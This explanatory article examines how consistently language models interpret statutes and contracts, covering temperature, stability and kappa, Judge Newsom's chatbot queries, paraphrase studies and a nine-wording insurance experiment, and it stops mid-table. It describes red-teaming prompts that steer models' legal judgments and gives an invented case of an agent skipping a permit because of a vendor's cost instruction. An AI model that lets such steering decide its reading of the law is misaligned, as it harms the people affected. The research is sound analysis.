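# How consistent language models' legal interpretations are across prompts and instances

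## What consistency means for a model that reads the law

People now ask large language models legal questions, such as what a word in a statute means or who should win a dispute. Companies also use these models to build AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, such as placing orders or filing forms. An agent acts on some reading of the law as it does these tasks, even if nobody has asked it for one. Researchers who study consistency examine whether a model gives the same answer to the same legal question when it is asked under different circumstances.

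A person who misreads an unclear statute breaks it once or a few times before somebody objects, but a model that misreads it may break it wherever a copy of the model meets the same situation, and a popular model runs as many copies at once. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, gives scale as one reason for Claude to be wary of acting on its own judgment, because errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct.

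### Instances and the policy they share

A model is a very large set of numbers that training has fixed. An instance is one running copy of the model, working on its own input. If a thousand customers use the same chat product at once, they get a thousand instances, all computing with the same numbers. The prompt is all the text an instance receives before it answers. It includes the user's question, any attached documents, and instructions from the deployer (the business that built the product on the model). The user usually doesn't see the deployer's instructions.

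Instances of a model share the same weights, so they share an AI policy, which is a standing disposition to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. Correlated noncompliance occurs when many instances depart from the official reading of a law in the same way because they share such a policy. The official reading is the interpretation given by the court or agency with authority over the question. The shared cause is part of the definition. If a street sign falls down and a hundred drivers park illegally, their violations are correlated too, but the cause is confined to one street and a new sign removes it, whereas a disposition produced by training is present wherever the model is used.

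Consistency is usually a virtue in legal advice. Two tenants with the same lease should get the same answer, and a model that answers them differently is unreliable. But a very consistent model can also repeat a single mistake to everyone who asks the same question.

### The proposal that agents should obey the law

How an agent reads the law matters most if its designers want it to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose making such obedience a legal requirement for AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when ordered to break them. They contrast this design with an "AI henchman", which serves its principal loyally and avoids illegal acts only when those acts would harm the principal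 too much. Their case is strongest for government because immunity doctrines often shield the state and its officials from lawsuits. They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they would let an agent take some legal risk.

In older proposals of this kind, programmers would translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead rely on the ability of current models to read statutes and cases in ordinary language. *Law-Following AI* concedes that an agent would lose much of its efficiency if it had to consult a human lawyer on every legal question, so the agent must usually judge for itself whether an act is lawful. The article also found that developers were already moving in this direction. At the time, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contained a rule that they comply with applicable laws.

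An agent that interprets statutes needs a method of interpretation. A textualist keeps to the words of a provision, while a purposivist considers its purpose, and the two can reach opposite results on the same facts. Human judges use different methods, and their differences partly offset one another. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) notes that law-following agents would require an explicit design decision about which method to use, and that society would have to be comfortable with "the automatic, large-scale execution of such choices".

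### How an instance arrives at a word

Instances with the same numbers can still give different answers, because chance enters the writing. A language model produces text one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word). From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, software draws the next word according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. In the form that Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give, the probability of word *i* is

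$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

where $y_i$ is the word's score, $T$ is the temperature and $N$ is the number of words in the vocabulary.

Suppose the model can choose between only two words, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the two terms are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so "yes" has a probability of 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. At temperature 0.5 the terms become $e^4 \approx 54.60$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, and the probability of "yes" rises to 88%. At temperature 2 it is 62%. The lower the temperature, the more likely the model is to choose the higher-scoring word.

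At temperature 1, about 27 in 100 instances would answer "no" to a question even though all the instances had computed the same scores. An AI policy is better thought of as a set of probabilities than as a fixed answer, and two instances with the same policy can differ in whether they comply with the law.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the highest-scoring word instead. Identical prompts should then produce identical text, but they often don't, probably because of how providers process many users' requests together. Atil and colleagues ran five models from 2023 and 2024 ten times each at temperature zero on multiple-choice tasks. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of the questions in a logic task, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. Agreement was lower when outputs were longer.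 These models are now outdated, but a single answer should still be treated as only one sample of a model's possible answers.

### Four ways to ask again

An invented ordinance illustrates what researchers can vary when they test consistency: "No person may sell food from a vehicle within 100 metres of a school without a permit." An agent that plans routes for street vendors must decide whether a cargo bicycle is a vehicle. A researcher can repeat the identical prompt, reword the question without changing its meaning, change only the material around the question, or ask another model. The results below are also invented.

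| What changes | What the model receives | Answers in 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Is a cargo bicycle a vehicle under this ordinance?" | Yes 20, no 0 |
| The wording | "Does 'vehicle' in this ordinance cover a cargo bicycle?" | Yes 19, no 1 |
| The surrounding material | The original question, after an instruction from the vendor to keep permit costs low | Yes 4, no 16 |
| The model | The original question, put to a second model | Yes 0, no 20 |

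A researcher who only repeated and reworded the question would call the first model consistent. But the working agent, whose prompt always contains the vendor's instruction, would skip the permit 16 times in 20. The second model always gives the opposite answer.

A model can also give different answers to identical calls without being affected by rewording. For example, a model might answer "yes" in 12 out of 20 calls under every wording. A researcher who tried each of two wordings once would see the answer change almost half the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48) and might blame the wording. Any test of wording sensitivity, the change in a model's answer when someone rephrases the question, therefore needs repeated identical calls as a baseline, as does any test that changes the surrounding material.

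Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, used that baseline in a test of contract reading. For each of 30 contracts, the model had to classify one target statement as something the contract supports, contradicts or does not mention. They sent the identical request twelve times, then made twelve more requests that varied whether 16 other statements were visible, whether the model had to classify those too, and whether the target came first or last. The added material had no bearing on the right answer. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on all 30 targets when the request was identical, and on 27 when the prompt varied. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 29 to 23, a drop of 20 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 7 to 37, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 24 to 22. With only 30 contracts, the smaller drops could be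 noise, but Sonnet's is harder to dismiss.

Average accuracy would have hidden most of this. Sonnet's accuracy was slightly higher in the varied arm (85.3% against 82.5%). In an earlier round of the same study, Terra changed 7 of 90 answers when it had to classify all the statements instead of one. Three changes corrected errors, three introduced errors, and the seventh replaced one wrong label with another, so its score did not change.

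Some changes in context should change the answer. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should share certain medical information more readily if the deployer's instructions describe an assistant for intensive-care teams, and withhold it if they mention emotionally vulnerable users. A new fact or a binding precedent should also change a legal answer, but the order of the questions should not. The vendor's wish to save money is a reason to look for a lawful way to avoid the permit, but it isn't evidence of what "vehicle" means. Rewording raises a similar but smaller difficulty, because lawyers can dispute whether two phrasings mean the same thing.

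A model's answers may also change over time because developers update their models. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) therefore checked answers to the same questions at different times, separately from its tests with identical and paraphrased prompts.

### Stability, percent agreement and kappa

Stability is the share of repeated, identical calls that return a model's most frequent answer. If 17 of 20 calls return "yes" and 3 return "no", stability is 17/20, or 85%. With two possible answers, stability cannot fall below 50%, so 55% is close to a coin toss. Atil and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of questions on which every run gives the same answer, which can be much lower than stability. If each call has a 95% chance of returning the usual answer, independently of the others, all ten calls return it only about 60% of the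 time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

Percent agreement is the share of questions on which two sets of answers match. The sets can come from two models, two wordings of the questions, or a model and a judge. When they come from two models, percent agreement measures cross-model agreement. For example, if two models both answer "yes" to 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, both answer "no" to 10, and differ on the other 20, their percent agreement is 80%.

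That figure flatters them, because each model answers "yes" 80 times in 100 and two such models would often match by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each model answers "yes" 80% of the time (the 20 disagreements are split evenly), $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If both models had instead answered "yes" to 40 questions and "no" to 40, with the same 20 disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters; the Bengali study used it to check whether its human experts graded alike.

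Kappa's correction for chance agreement can make it a misleading measure of correlated noncompliance. If two models answer "no permit needed" to every question, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined (0/0), even though their users all break the ordinance together. Kappa better indicates whether two models respond to the same features of a case, while percent agreement shows how often they would act alike.

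### Ordinary meaning, hard cases and official readings

None of these numbers depends on what the ordinance means. When a statute leaves a word undefined, courts commonly begin with its ordinary meaning, which is what it would mean to an ordinary speaker. Whether a cargo bicycle is a "vehicle" in this sense depends partly on how people use the word, and a survey could provide evidence of that. The question may still be a hard case, meaning one on which competent lawyers or judges disagree. A dictionary's definition of "vehicle" may cover the bicycle, while a judge who thinks the city only wanted to keep engines away from children may hold that the ordinance does not. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish questions where the law is merely hard to discern from those where it is indeterminate, meaning that even a perfect reader would find no answer.

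An official reading settles the matter in practice. If the responsible court holds that a cargo bicycle is a vehicle, vendors need the permit, whatever their customers call it. Before the court has ruled, an agent needs another guide. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own reasoning might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to act on its prediction of how a court would decide, though they see limits. Many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. The prediction must also exclude illegitimate influence, because being able to bribe the judge does not make an act lawful.

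Tying agents to courts also makes their interpretations more uniform. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge changing how every law-following agent interprets the law at once, which would spread that judge's mistakes and peculiar views much further than today. They suggest sending disputes over these interpretations first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country.

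When a law has no official reading yet, correlated noncompliance may become visible only in hindsight. Every instance could act for months on a reading that many lawyers would have defended before a court rejects it.

### Consistent and wrong

*Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of models and ordinary meaning, reports a useful distinction from earlier work. A reliability gap exists when a model's answers are not consistent and reproducible. An epistemic gap exists when the answers do not accurately measure what people take the words to mean, and making the answers consistent does not close it.

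In the contract study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer across all variations on 28 of 30 targets, and six of those answers were wrong. Sonnet 5 did so on only 25, but just one of those answers was wrong. Taking the majority of repeated answers does little to correct such errors, because the model makes them every time. When Zhang and colleagues extended the test to 93 more contracts, 42% of Sonnet's wrong or invalid responses and 61% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's came from targets on which the model gave the same wrong answer all twelve times.

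## Judges' questions to chatbots and the first tests with paraphrases

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, asked chatbots two questions about ordinary meaning in 2024 and printed the answers in his opinions. Neither set of answers decided a case. Law professors were already testing this use of chatbots on contracts and statutes, and much of the dispute since then has concerned the finding that the models of that time often changed their answers when a question was reworded.

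### "Landscaping" and "physically restrained"

In the Eleventh Circuit's *Snell* decision (2024), James Snell wanted his insurer to defend him in a lawsuit over an in-ground trampoline he had installed. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. Judge Newsom first checked dictionaries but could not draw a single test from them. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and requiring it to be done for appearance would exclude regrading a yard to keep a basement dry. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it was not landscaping, but he distrusted that feeling because he could not explain it.

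One of his law clerks then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered that it means altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and listed paths, fences and water features among its examples. When they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, it answered yes. Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, gave a similar definition but said that whether installing the trampoline is landscaping depends on how one defines the term. Newsom later decided that only the general question was proper, because he wanted the models to define words as a dictionary does, not apply them to the facts of a case. The court did not need the chatbots' answers, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

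The second question came up that September in the Eleventh Circuit's *Deleon* decision (2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery without touching him. The federal Sentencing Guidelines call for a heavier sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and two earlier Eleventh Circuit decisions had applied that phrase to robbers who only held their victims at gunpoint. One judge in the case counted four other appeals courts that read the phrase that broadly and at least five that require something more physical, so this was a hard case.

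ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, defined the phrase as limiting someone's movement by physical force or some kind of device. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave largely the same definition. Newsom then asked Claude the same question again in the same chat, so the second prompt also contained the first exchange. The new answer was shorter and had fewer examples, which worried him because a printed dictionary does not change within seconds. He therefore asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash the question ten times each, each time in a new chat. The thirty answers varied in length, phrasing and number of examples. Every answer from ChatGPT and Claude mentioned physical force, physical means or physical barriers. Gemini's answers did not always use those words, but their examples all involved human touch or a tangible object. A clerk also ran the question at temperature zero and got a definition that expressly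 excluded "verbal commands or psychological tactics".

Newsom came to see the variation as a virtue. He reasoned that if one could ask every speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means, no two answers would match word for word, but together they would reveal a common core, which is the ordinary meaning. He thought models trained on what people write should show the same pattern.

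Newsom's experiment kept the wording of the question fixed, so it bears on stability but not on sensitivity to wording. He read thirty paragraphs and judged that they shared a core, which is plausible but less precise than a count of yes and no answers would be. That core also conflicted with the court's reading. The court upheld Deleon's longer sentence because its precedents treat pointing a gun at someone as physical restraint, and Newsom concurred because those precedents bound him, though he thinks they are wrong. The models were asked only about ordinary language, and all thirty answers would have been wrong if taken as statements of that circuit's law.

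### The case for asking a model

Newsom's main argument was that the models' training data, hundreds of billions of words from sources ranging from novels to comment threads, is a wide sample of how people use language. Chatbots also cost little, and they can define phrases such as "physically restrained" that he couldn't find in any reputable dictionary. A survey would be good evidence too, but judges don't have the time or money to run one for every disputed word.

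Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had made a related argument about contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), they argued that models do not need to be perfectly accurate, because "good enough" readings would still be more consistent and more affordable than what courts now provide. That argument depends on the models being consistent, so Arbel and Hoffman tested consistency in five scenarios, using 20 machine-written paraphrases of each prompt.

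One of their examples also shows the limits of consistency. They gave models a whole loan agreement and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence that the borrower could repay early. According to *Beyond Words*, Scher's (2025) student note in the *Southern California Law Review*, the models concluded over many runs that the agreement clearly ruled out early repayment. The court in the real case had held that the language could reasonably be read in more than one way.

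In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) imagine a judge who must decide whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers bicycles. The judge has found an excellent survey of the town's residents, but it is missing the page that shows whether 99% or 1% of them think "vehicle" includes a bicycle. Engel and McAdams doubt that any theory of interpretation would tell the judge not to bother looking for the page. They think the useful evidence is a distribution of replies, which a model's single best reply doesn't show, so they chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over GPT-4 and ran each prompt 100 times.

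In a 2020 study, Kevin Tobia asked more than 2,800 English speakers whether a bus, a bicycle, a skateboard and other objects were vehicles. Engel and McAdams used his percentages as a benchmark for GPT's replies to four kinds of prompt, some of which failed. The one that worked best, which they call a belief prompt, asked for a reply on a Likert scale, a short range of graded answers. They then used it to test whether GPT's replies changed when the prompt named one of five rules containing the word "vehicle", or one of six purposes that a rule might serve. They warn that the wrong methods yield "a form of junk science".

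A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objects that these percentages measure how likely GPT is to say yes, not how people understand the word. Engel and McAdams agree and rely on the benchmark to connect the two. But they needed Tobia's survey to find out which prompt worked, and a judge who has a survey of the disputed word hardly needs the model. The method is useful only if a prompt chosen for its success with "vehicle" also works for words that nobody has surveyed.

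Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, later tested the same word by having GPT-4o play each of Tobia's 2,835 respondents, with realistic demographic details. Kruse found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and human distributions (p = 0.915), but this does not show that no difference exists. The published survey may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

### Two thousand wordings

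In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi raised the number of paraphrases for each of Arbel and Hoffman's five scenarios from 20 to 2,000. He also changed the measure, asking the model to answer each wording with a number from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes") and then averaging the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than using the number it printed. If a model gave a probability of 70% to "100", 20% to "50" and 10% to "0", its score for that wording would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 80.

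GPT-4o was highly sensitive to wording. According to Scher's account of Choi's October 2025 manuscript, it sometimes expressed complete confidence in one answer, and equal confidence in the opposite answer when the same question was worded slightly differently. *Not ready for the bench* adds that different models were unreliable in different ways.

Choi read probabilities because printed answers depend on temperature, which is an arbitrary setting. Scher goes too far in concluding that variation in printed answers is an artifact and carries no information about a model's real uncertainty. At a temperature of 1, the share of calls that return an answer approaches the probability the model gives it, so repeated calls recover the same information more slowly. At other temperatures, the share is a distorted estimate of that probability. Newsom used free chat products whose temperature he could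 neither see nor set, and with ten calls to each model he could not have corrected for the distortion.

Choi also measured agreement between models. He asked eight models and 1,007 people the same questions about ordinary meaning. Scher reports a coefficient of 0.051 for the models and 0.285 for the people, and prints it as *p*, presumably for rho, the usual symbol for a correlation. A correlation of 0 means that one respondent's answers do not help predict another's. Scher infers that when one model chose a reading, another was as likely to choose the opposite as to agree. This would follow only if the answers divided about evenly, since two models that both usually answer "yes" will often match by chance. The human figure is also low, so many of these questions probably divided people too.

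### Eight cases from the Ninth Circuit

Scher applied Choi's method to real disputes and used the court's decision as the benchmark. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the eight cases between January 2023 and January 2025, and in each it said expressly whether the disputed text was ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 100 paraphrases of a question about each text, and GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, answered them on the scale from 0 to 100.

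| Case | Disputed text | Court's finding | Average score | Scores across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buero | "time of authorized attendance" | Ambiguous | 66 | Clusters near 0, 50 and 100 |
| Gonzales | "function or duty" | Clear, two judges disagreeing | About 100 | Steady |
| Leuthauser | "investigative or law enforcement officers" | Clear | 32 | Clusters near 0, 50 and 100 |
| M&T Farms | "farming activity" | Ambiguous | 98 | Steady |
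| Toledo | "charged with" | Clear | 43 | Clusters near 0, 50 and 100, some between 50 and 100 |
| Paulson | "on the date of the decedent's death" | Clear, one judge disagreeing | Overwhelmingly "yes" | Steady |
| Scheu | "abduct" | Clear | 99 | Steady, with two outliers |
| Trumbull | "large capacity magazine" | Ambiguous, one judge disagreeing | 100 | Steady |

Scher counted an average near the middle of the scale as a finding of ambiguity and one near either end as a finding of clarity. By that rule, GPT-4 Turbo differed from the court in four of the eight cases (Leuthauser, M&T Farms, Toledo and Trumbull). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 84%, so the 50% rate is only a rough estimate of how often the model would differ from courts in general.

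In two of the cases, the difference between the model and the court would not have mattered to an agent that has to act on the law. In Trumbull, the prompt asked whether a Glock 17 loaded with 17 rounds could accept a large capacity magazine, and the model answered 100 every time. The court found "large" ambiguous and deferred to the Sentencing Commission, which sets the line at more than fifteen rounds, so the model's answer agreed with the official reading. In M&T Farms, the court also called the text ambiguous, then adopted an agency's interpretation that matched the model's "yes".

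Paulson is the reverse. A federal statute makes people personally liable for unpaid estate tax if they receive property from an estate "or" have it "on the date of the decedent's death". The court held that the date limits only those who already have the property, so people who receive it years later are also liable. GPT-4 Turbo applied the date to both groups under nearly every wording. Scher counts this as a match because the court and the model both treated the text as clear, even though the model adopted the reading the court rejected. A tax assistant built on the model would have repeatedly told people who received property later that they owed nothing.

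### Choosing a wording to get a wanted answer

If a model's answer depends on the wording of the prompt, somebody who wants a particular answer can look for wording that produces it. Newsom raised this risk in *Snell*, writing that lawyers and judges might shop among models or adjust their queries, though they can already shop among dictionaries. He recommended that users try several prompts and several models and report both the prompts and the range of results.

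Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, red-teamed chatbots by deliberately looking for prompts that would produce biased judgments about ordinary meaning. They found that very subtle changes in a judge's prompt, which the judge might not intend, could lead to opposite results. They call this "prejudiced prompting" and conclude that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal text means. They would still let judges test their reasoning against a model, since it may bring up arguments the judges have overlooked.

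A search of that kind shows that steering is possible, but not how often an innocent change of wording flips an answer, because the experimenters were looking for flips. Even fairly rare flips are enough for a determined lawyer. If one wording in ten yields the wanted answer, a lawyer who tries 20 independent wordings has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Disclosure helps only if it includes the wordings the lawyer discarded. Averaging over a large set of machine-written paraphrases, as Choi and Scher did, leaves less room for choice, but someone still has to write the original question. ChatGPT and Bard gave different answers only to the narrower of Newsom's two questions about landscaping, which shows how much the choice of original question matters.

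In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reexamined the advocates' examples, including *Snell* and a case over the canal breaches during Hurricane Katrina. They found that small changes to the model, its settings or its input could change the output dramatically, often by enough to change who would win. They compare a judge's one-off query to a consumer survey with a single respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

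Their second objection would apply even if every answer were perfectly consistent. They introduce the distinction between a reliability gap and an epistemic gap, and illustrate the epistemic gap with a study that asks breakfast-cereal consumers for the surface temperature of the sun. Such a study could have an enormous sample and pass every statistical test, but it would still measure only what people think the temperature is. They argue that attempts to close one gap tend to widen the other. For example, Arbel and Hoffman's precise measurements of a model's internal probabilities make the method more repeatable but do not show why those probabilities should count as evidence of meaning.

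### Ambiguous text or unsteady model

An advocate of the method could answer Choi that people disagree about unclear words, so a good measure of ordinary meaning should give mixed results on them. If 60% of paraphrases produce a "yes", perhaps about 60% of people would say yes.

Two models can produce the same mixture in different ways. Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers "yes" under a particular wording. If the answer is scored 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", its total variance over all wordings and repeated calls splits into two parts:

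$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{answer}) = \operatorname{E}[p(1-p)] + \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

The first part comes from chance within each wording, and the second from differences between wordings. If a model has a 50% probability of answering "yes" under every wording, the first part is 0.25 and the second is zero. If it is certain of "yes" under half the wordings and certain of "no" under the rest, the total is still 0.25, but all of it comes from the second part. Scher's three scattered cases look more like the second example, since many individual wordings produced scores near 0 or 100.

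Scher treats this pattern as proof that the variation is spurious, arguing that people's answers would form a smooth curve with most near the middle. That is a guess, because the study didn't survey anyone. People could instead each be quite sure and disagree with one another, and an advocate could argue that each paraphrase elicits a different person's view. An ambiguous text may also leave a model so evenly balanced between answers that a small change in wording decides which one it gives.

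The two explanations differ on where variation should occur. If it measures ambiguity, it should be larger for texts that divide competent readers. Scher's table allows a rough check, though Scher did not use it this way. In five of the eight cases, the court or at least one judge found ambiguity, but GPT-4 Turbo's answers scattered in only one of them. The answers scattered in two of the other three cases, where the table records a finding of clarity and no disagreement. This is the opposite of what the ambiguity explanation predicts. Eight cases are too few to settle the question, and judges rely on precedent, canons of interpretation and deference to agencies, so their disagreements are an imperfect guide to how ordinary readers would divide.

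A better test would use texts on which we already know how people's answers divide, as we do for the objects in Tobia's survey. Researchers would ask a model each question in many wordings, repeating each wording several times, and give the same wordings at random to people. The ambiguity explanation would gain support if the model's share of "yes" answers followed the human share from object to object, and if the model almost always gave the same answer on whether a bus is a vehicle. If the model changed its answers on objects that people find easy, or if different models changed their answers on different wordings, the inconsistency would come from the models. If people changed their answers on the same wordings as the model, the paraphrases had altered the meaning of the question. This is a real danger when a machine writes 2,000 paraphrases, too many for anyone to read closely. *Not ready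 for the bench* provides part of such a comparison, having tested models on 138 insurance disputes in nine wordings each.

The source of the variation has practical consequences for agents. A deployer usually writes the instructions once, and every instance of the product receives them. If a model is certain of its reading under any one wording but the reading changes with the wording, every instance of that product would give the same reading. A second product built on the same model with slightly different instructions might consistently give the opposite reading.

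## 138 insurance disputes in nine wordings

In *Prompting from the bench*, the published version of *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min, Waldon and Schneider asked one question in nine forms about each of 138 insurance disputes and counted the verdicts. Jonathan Choi used 2,000 machine-generated paraphrases, some of which strayed far from the original wording. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) criticizes Choi for reporting how widely a model's scores spread but not how often its verdict flips, which is what matters to the people in the dispute.

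### One dispute, nine questions

The disputes come from an earlier survey led by Brandon Waldon, who based them on real insurance contracts. Each includes a type of coverage, its definition and a description of a loss. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". A minor accident damages his GPS navigation system while it is in the car, and he files a claim.

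The prompt told the model to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". It then asked, in one of the nine forms below, whether the insurance covered Steve. The third column gives the reply that counts as a verdict for Steve. The last column shows the verdicts of a hypothetical model that always replies "yes", or "A" when it has to choose between options.

| Form | Question | Reply that means "covered" | Verdict if the reply is always "yes" or "A" |
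|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is Steve covered, yes or no? | Yes | Covered |
| No/yes | Is Steve covered, no or yes? | Yes | Covered |
| Negation | Is Steve not covered, yes or no? | No | Not covered |
| Agreement | Do you agree that "Steve is covered"? | Yes | Covered |
| Agreement with negation | Do you agree that "Steve is not covered"? | No | Not covered |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that "Steve is covered"? | No | Not covered |
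| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree that "Steve is not covered"? | Yes | Covered |
| Options | A. Steve is covered. B. Steve is not covered. | A | Covered |
| Options flipped | A. Steve is not covered. B. Steve is covered. | B | Not covered |

Purushothama and colleagues took a model's judgment from the probabilities it assigned to the possible first words of its reply, not from the text it wrote. They added up the probabilities for "yes", "Yes" and "YES", did the same for "no", and recorded the verdict with the larger total. If "yes" had 55% and "no" had 30%, with the other 15% going to unrelated words, the answer to the plain yes/no form would count as "covered".

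Reading the probabilities directly avoids random variation from sampling, so this experiment needs no baseline of repeated identical calls. However, the experiment counts a small shift from 51% "yes" to 49% as a changed verdict, the same as a shift from 99% to 1%.

Seven of the 15 models had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Another seven had also been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. Anyone can download these 14 models, which included Meta's Llama 3 models in four sizes, Google's Gemma and the older GPT-2. The fifteenth was GPT-4, a commercial model with further training.

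### Both verdicts, almost every time

Fifteen models each judged 138 disputes, making 2,070 model-dispute pairs. The model gave the same verdict for all nine wordings in only nine pairs, five of which came from GPT-4. If each verdict had been a coin toss, all nine would have matched in about one pair in 256. That is about eight of the 2,070 pairs, so by this count the 15 models together were barely more consistent than chance.

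Unanimity is a severe standard, though, because one odd form is enough to spoil it. The full counts are kinder to GPT-4. Its more frequent verdict held in all nine forms for 5 disputes, in eight forms for 63, in seven for 57, in six for 9 and in five for 4. On average, the share of forms that returned the majority verdict was

$$\frac{5\times 9 + 63\times 8 + 57\times 7 + 9\times 6 + 4\times 5}{138\times 9} = \frac{1022}{1242} \approx 82\%$$

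With two possible verdicts, the more common one must appear in at least five of the nine forms (56%), and coin tosses would average 64%. GPT-4 was well above chance, but someone who asked it about a dispute in one random form would still have got its less common verdict about 18% of the time.

Some forms produced far more minority verdicts than others. The plain yes/no question accounted for 3% of them, the reversed "no or yes" version for 5%, and the disagreement form for 21%. The disagreement form, the two forms that ask about agreement or disagreement with a negated statement, and the first of the option forms together accounted for about two thirds. Even without those four, the models' verdicts on the remaining five forms were unanimous only 33% of the time. The share of disputes that Llama-70B-Inst, the largest downloadable instruction-tuned model in this group, judged covered shifted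 by 46 percentage points when "not" was inserted into the statement it was asked to agree with.

### A rigid habit that looks like instability

A model can change its verdict because it weighs the dispute differently each time, or because it ignores the dispute and always gives the same reply. The imaginary model in the table's last column always gives the same reply, so it finds for Steve in five forms and against him in four, and it would split 5 to 4 on all the other disputes too. "Yes" means "covered" in four of the seven yes/no forms and "not covered" in three, while always choosing the same letter in the two option forms gives one verdict for each side. A model that always answered "no" would also split 5 to 4, but in favor of "not covered".

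Llama-1B-Inst, one of the smallest models, did almost exactly this. It split 5 to 4 on 129 of the 138 disputes and 6 to 3 on the other nine. Coin tosses would have produced a 5-to-4 split on about half of the disputes. On the plain yes/no question, it answered "covered" all 138 times. These counts are very hard to explain if its answers depended on the policies' wording, though they don't prove that it answered "yes" to everything.

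Its average majority share is 56%, lower than coin flips would give, so by this measure it is the least consistent of the 15 models. Yet its behavior is extremely uniform. Suppose one insurer builds a claims assistant on such a model and prompts it with "Is the customer covered?" for every claim, while another insurer's assistant uses "Is the customer not covered?" Every instance at the first company approves every claim, and every instance at the second refuses every claim. If the law requires insurers to pay valid claims, the second company breaks it every time it receives one. A researcher who saw only the 5-to-4 splits might have concluded that the model was too erratic to make the same error in every instance.

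Grouping the verdicts by form shows whether they depend on the form alone. If a model gives the same verdict on every dispute within a form, and the verdict changes only when the form does, then the form determines the verdict. If the form that produces a different verdict from the others varies from one dispute to the next, the model is at least responding to something in the disputes.

Llama-1B-Inst was an extreme case of a common problem. When asked the plain yes/no question, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of those six gave it in all 138.

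### Steadier models were not always closer to people

More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had judged the same disputes in Waldon's survey, with about 30 answers for each. A majority of them found for the policyholder in 84 of the 138 disputes. Purushothama and colleagues compared the share of people who answered "covered" with the gap between the model's two probabilities,

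$$\Delta = p(\text{covered}) - p(\text{not covered})$$

which runs from −1, when the model is certain of "not covered", to 1, when it is certain of "covered". They fitted a straight line to the 138 points and reported R², the fraction of the variation in human answers that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean that the human share could be read off the model's probabilities exactly, and 0 that the probabilities were no help.

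They also drew a cut-off where the line crosses 50% and counted how often the model fell on the same side as the human majority. Always guessing "covered" would be right in 61% of disputes. The table gives both results for five models, using whichever form fitted the human answers best. The average majority shares are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Verdicts on the plain yes/no form (covered / not covered) | Average majority share over nine forms | Best R² | Accuracy with the fitted cut-off |
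|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 / 61 | 82% | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama-8B-Inst | 0 / 138 | 77% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 131 / 7 | 75% | 0.06 | 60% |
| Llama-70B-Inst | 59 / 79 | 71% | 0.52 | 79% |
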